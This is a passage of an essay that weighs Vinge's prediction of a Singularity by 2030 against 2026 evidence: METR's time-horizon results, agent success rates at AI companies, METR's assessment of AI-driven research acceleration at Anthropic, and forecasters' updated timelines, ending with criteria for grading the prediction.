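| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Measured May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated in 2020 that AGI would arrive around 2050. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that by March, Opus 4.6 had made her software forecasts look much too conservative.

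The later figures are very uncertain. METR can find a model's limit only if its tasks include plenty that the model fails. Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest, so its true horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. By May, almost none of the tasks were too hard for Mythos Preview. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objected that this was true only at 50% success, which he thought was a low bar. He said there was plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours.

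The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AIs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the AIs as tasks that took 30 minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Increasing an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the improvement between GPT-4 and o1 was within the easier range. The improvement since then has been outside that range, so it is more impressive than a straight line on METR's graph suggests.

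On 20 November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

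These failures matter more for Vinge's definition than another doubling of the time horizon would. They also matter for his argument, because an AI must be able to tell whether it has succeeded in order to improve itself.

### Tasks at work

Most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer scores the results, the AI doesn't have to deal with anyone else, and mistakes have consequences in few tasks. Witkin also complains that METR timed too few people and that they were not representative.

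OpenAI and Google have published figures on their internal use of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. From these figures, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment in the agents' favour. Forecasts based on METR's tasks give times 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

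Part of that gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If company researchers are that fast, a gap of three or four times remains. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend.

At lower rates of success, OpenAI's agents improved faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the share of research tasks that agents completed without help:

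| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length at which they succeed about 30% of the time more than doubled in seven months. The two results are compatible if agents are getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones. Someone who can check the work and try again benefits from this progress immediately, but an AI working alone needs to be reliable. These estimates come from OpenAI, which sells the agents.

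### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's argument depends on machines that design better machines. The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and METR interviewed about 15 staff members.

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and compared the index's growth before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about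 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

The result is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

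Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave outsiders to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it needs their permission to do this kind of work.

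Anthropic's own estimates were a little lower than METR's. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company had estimated six weeks earlier, in its technical report for Claude Opus 5.5, that the speed-up was at least 1.5 times. It later estimated 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that only Anthropic could use. Thezvi says that without any unreleased models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

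Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported a far larger effect. In informal polls, they estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and question framing of an earlier Anthropic survey.

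Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, a company might move only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster but doesn't speed up the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments. The whole job then takes about 50% of the original time (45% + 55% ÷ 12). Making the fast part infinitely fast would save only about another 5% of the original time. Yudkowsky's old series of ever-shorter doublings did not account for this limit.

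OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. Earlier in the year, METR had also tried a more direct test, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each AI could spend up to $10,000. The best two cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%, and METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. AI was therefore worth using, but people got more for their money on a larger budget. Newer models may do better.

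In an intelligence explosion, each improvement must make the next one come sooner, by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. A pace that doubles once and stays there does not meet that condition. METR's figure of 1.9 compares two average rates, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. The loop that Good described may have started, but people still do an essential part of the work. According to McCandlish's statement, METR concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

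### Vinge's signs

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs and leave the truly productive work to a shrinking elite. AI agents now do a growing part of AI research, which is among the highest-level jobs, but they are best at the routine parts. At OpenAI, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

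There are also hints of the elite. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, while one in ten used $23,000 or more. When the researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. However, the question was hypothetical, and OpenAI was still hiring people for its safety research.

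Vinge's 2007 account of how the Singularity might fail begins with people continuing to produce software by ordinary software engineering. Agents now write and test a great deal of code, so this is no longer quite the case, but engineers still have to supervise them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

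Vinge's next symptom was that large software projects would fail more and more spectacularly. The Riemann proof is a counterexample if it holds up, because few human teams have ever written anything 17 million lines long. But Lean checks every line of a proof, and nothing comparable checks whether an air-traffic system will do what its users need. The proof would therefore show that AI can manage enormous projects when a computer can check the result, but not that it can manage the kind Vinge was worried about.

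He then expected customers to lose interest in better hardware because they couldn't use it. So far, AI companies have instead wanted all the computing power they can get, and METR saw no sign that a shortage would stop progress at Anthropic within a year. Demand could still collapse if investors lost patience, and Mother Jones notes that the funding is not certain to continue.

Vinge also thought the runaway might surprise the researchers who set it off. METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But they were outside observers, and people at the AI companies had been describing the speed-up for months.

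The signs of failure that Vinge listed are mostly absent, and higher-level work is changing roughly as he predicted. This is good evidence that AI has not stalled, but Vinge never said how long the signs would precede the Singularity, so they don't help much in choosing between 2029 and 2040 as its date. In his 2010 talk, Vinge expected AI researchers to achieve everything optimists had hoped for. If they didn't, he added, "what refractory problems remain will be revelations in themselves". At present, judgement looks like the best candidate for such a problem.

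### What forecasters expect now

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.
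- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI can automate all white-collar work.

The group has quickly moved its dates earlier. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's median had been about 2030.

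| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures, November 2026 | All white-collar work automatable | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| thezvi, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Goertzel, 2026 | AGI | 2029, possibly 2027 or 2032 |

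None of these events quite matches the one Vinge forecast. A Superhuman AI Researcher might be very bad at writing fiction. An AI that can automate all white-collar work comes closer, but it might still be unable to write a novel as good as the best human ones. Forecasters at AI Futures expect the first machine to build better ones quickly, so in their view Vinge's event may come only months later. Someone who doubts this feedback loop can accept the first date without accepting the later ones.

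Lifland's change of mind resembles Yudkowsky's in 2001, when one new argument led him to move his Singularity forecast forward by many years. Lifland had better evidence, because an outside group had measured real systems and the forecasters published their reasoning. But much of METR's evidence is secret, and the public part is consistent with a speed-up as low as 1.1. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thinks some people are overreacting, although he would be surprised if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless someone had slowed the work down.

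In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of AI Futures admit that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers, but that speedup is hard to measure for the reasons METR gave about surveys.

Marcus and Naam doubt that such extrapolations can date superintelligence at all. Marcus wrote in May that an AI which can do a 16-hour programming task may still be unable to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. He saw no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence. Naam accepts that AI is impressive, but thinks forecasters should now use data from real workplaces. Neither argument rules out 2030. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at METR's rate of one every four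 months, or ten years at one every two years.

Under the illustrative figures given earlier for Vinge's interval, someone who is still as sure of a singularity by 2030 as he was in 1993 must give each of the four remaining years nearly a 24% chance. The AI Futures range for white-collar work is well above 24% for 2027 alone. Vinge's outer limit of 2030 might have seemed recklessly early when he died in 2024, but it is now late by that group's standards.

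### Grading the forecasts at the end of 2030

Vinge will have been right if, by 31 December 2030, someone has created a machine that the best people can't reliably beat at any intellectual or creative task. Testers should include tasks they devised after the machine was finished, so that its makers can't have trained it on them. They should also include work without an answer key, such as novels and research proposals, and experts should judge it without knowing who or what produced it.

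| What exists at the end of 2030 | Vinge's limit | Goertzel's AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that the best people can't beat at anything intellectual or creative | Right | Right |
| A machine that runs AI research by itself but writes poor fiction | Disputed | Probably right |
| A machine as good as a competent professional at most things, but not as good as the best | Wrong | Right |
| Machines that prove theorems but need people to choose problems and correct their work | Wrong | Wrong |

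The second row is the most likely to cause argument. Such a machine would fail the 2007 definition but could set off the runaway change Vinge had in mind. His defenders could point to his 1993 paper, where he required only "greater than human intelligence". A machine that could redesign itself could presumably learn to write, so the dispute would probably be short if the runaway change followed.

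Expert judges might also disagree about whose novels are better, and no measurement would settle it. If judges consistently prefer the machine's novels to those of the best human writers, that should be enough, even if some critics dissent.

Vinge's forecast would still count as wrong if it missed because of a deliberate pause in AI development. He attached no conditions to it in 1993, and the exception he later made for catastrophes does not cover an agreement to slow down. AI Futures did make an exception for a slowdown, so a pause in 2027 would make its forecast impossible to grade, while Vinge's would remain open.

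It may not be clear until some time in 2031 whether Vinge was right. He forecast when a superhuman machine would be created, so he would be right even if a company finished one in December 2030 and told nobody for months. Companies already have unreleased models, including three in METR's study that Anthropic had trained between July and October 2026.
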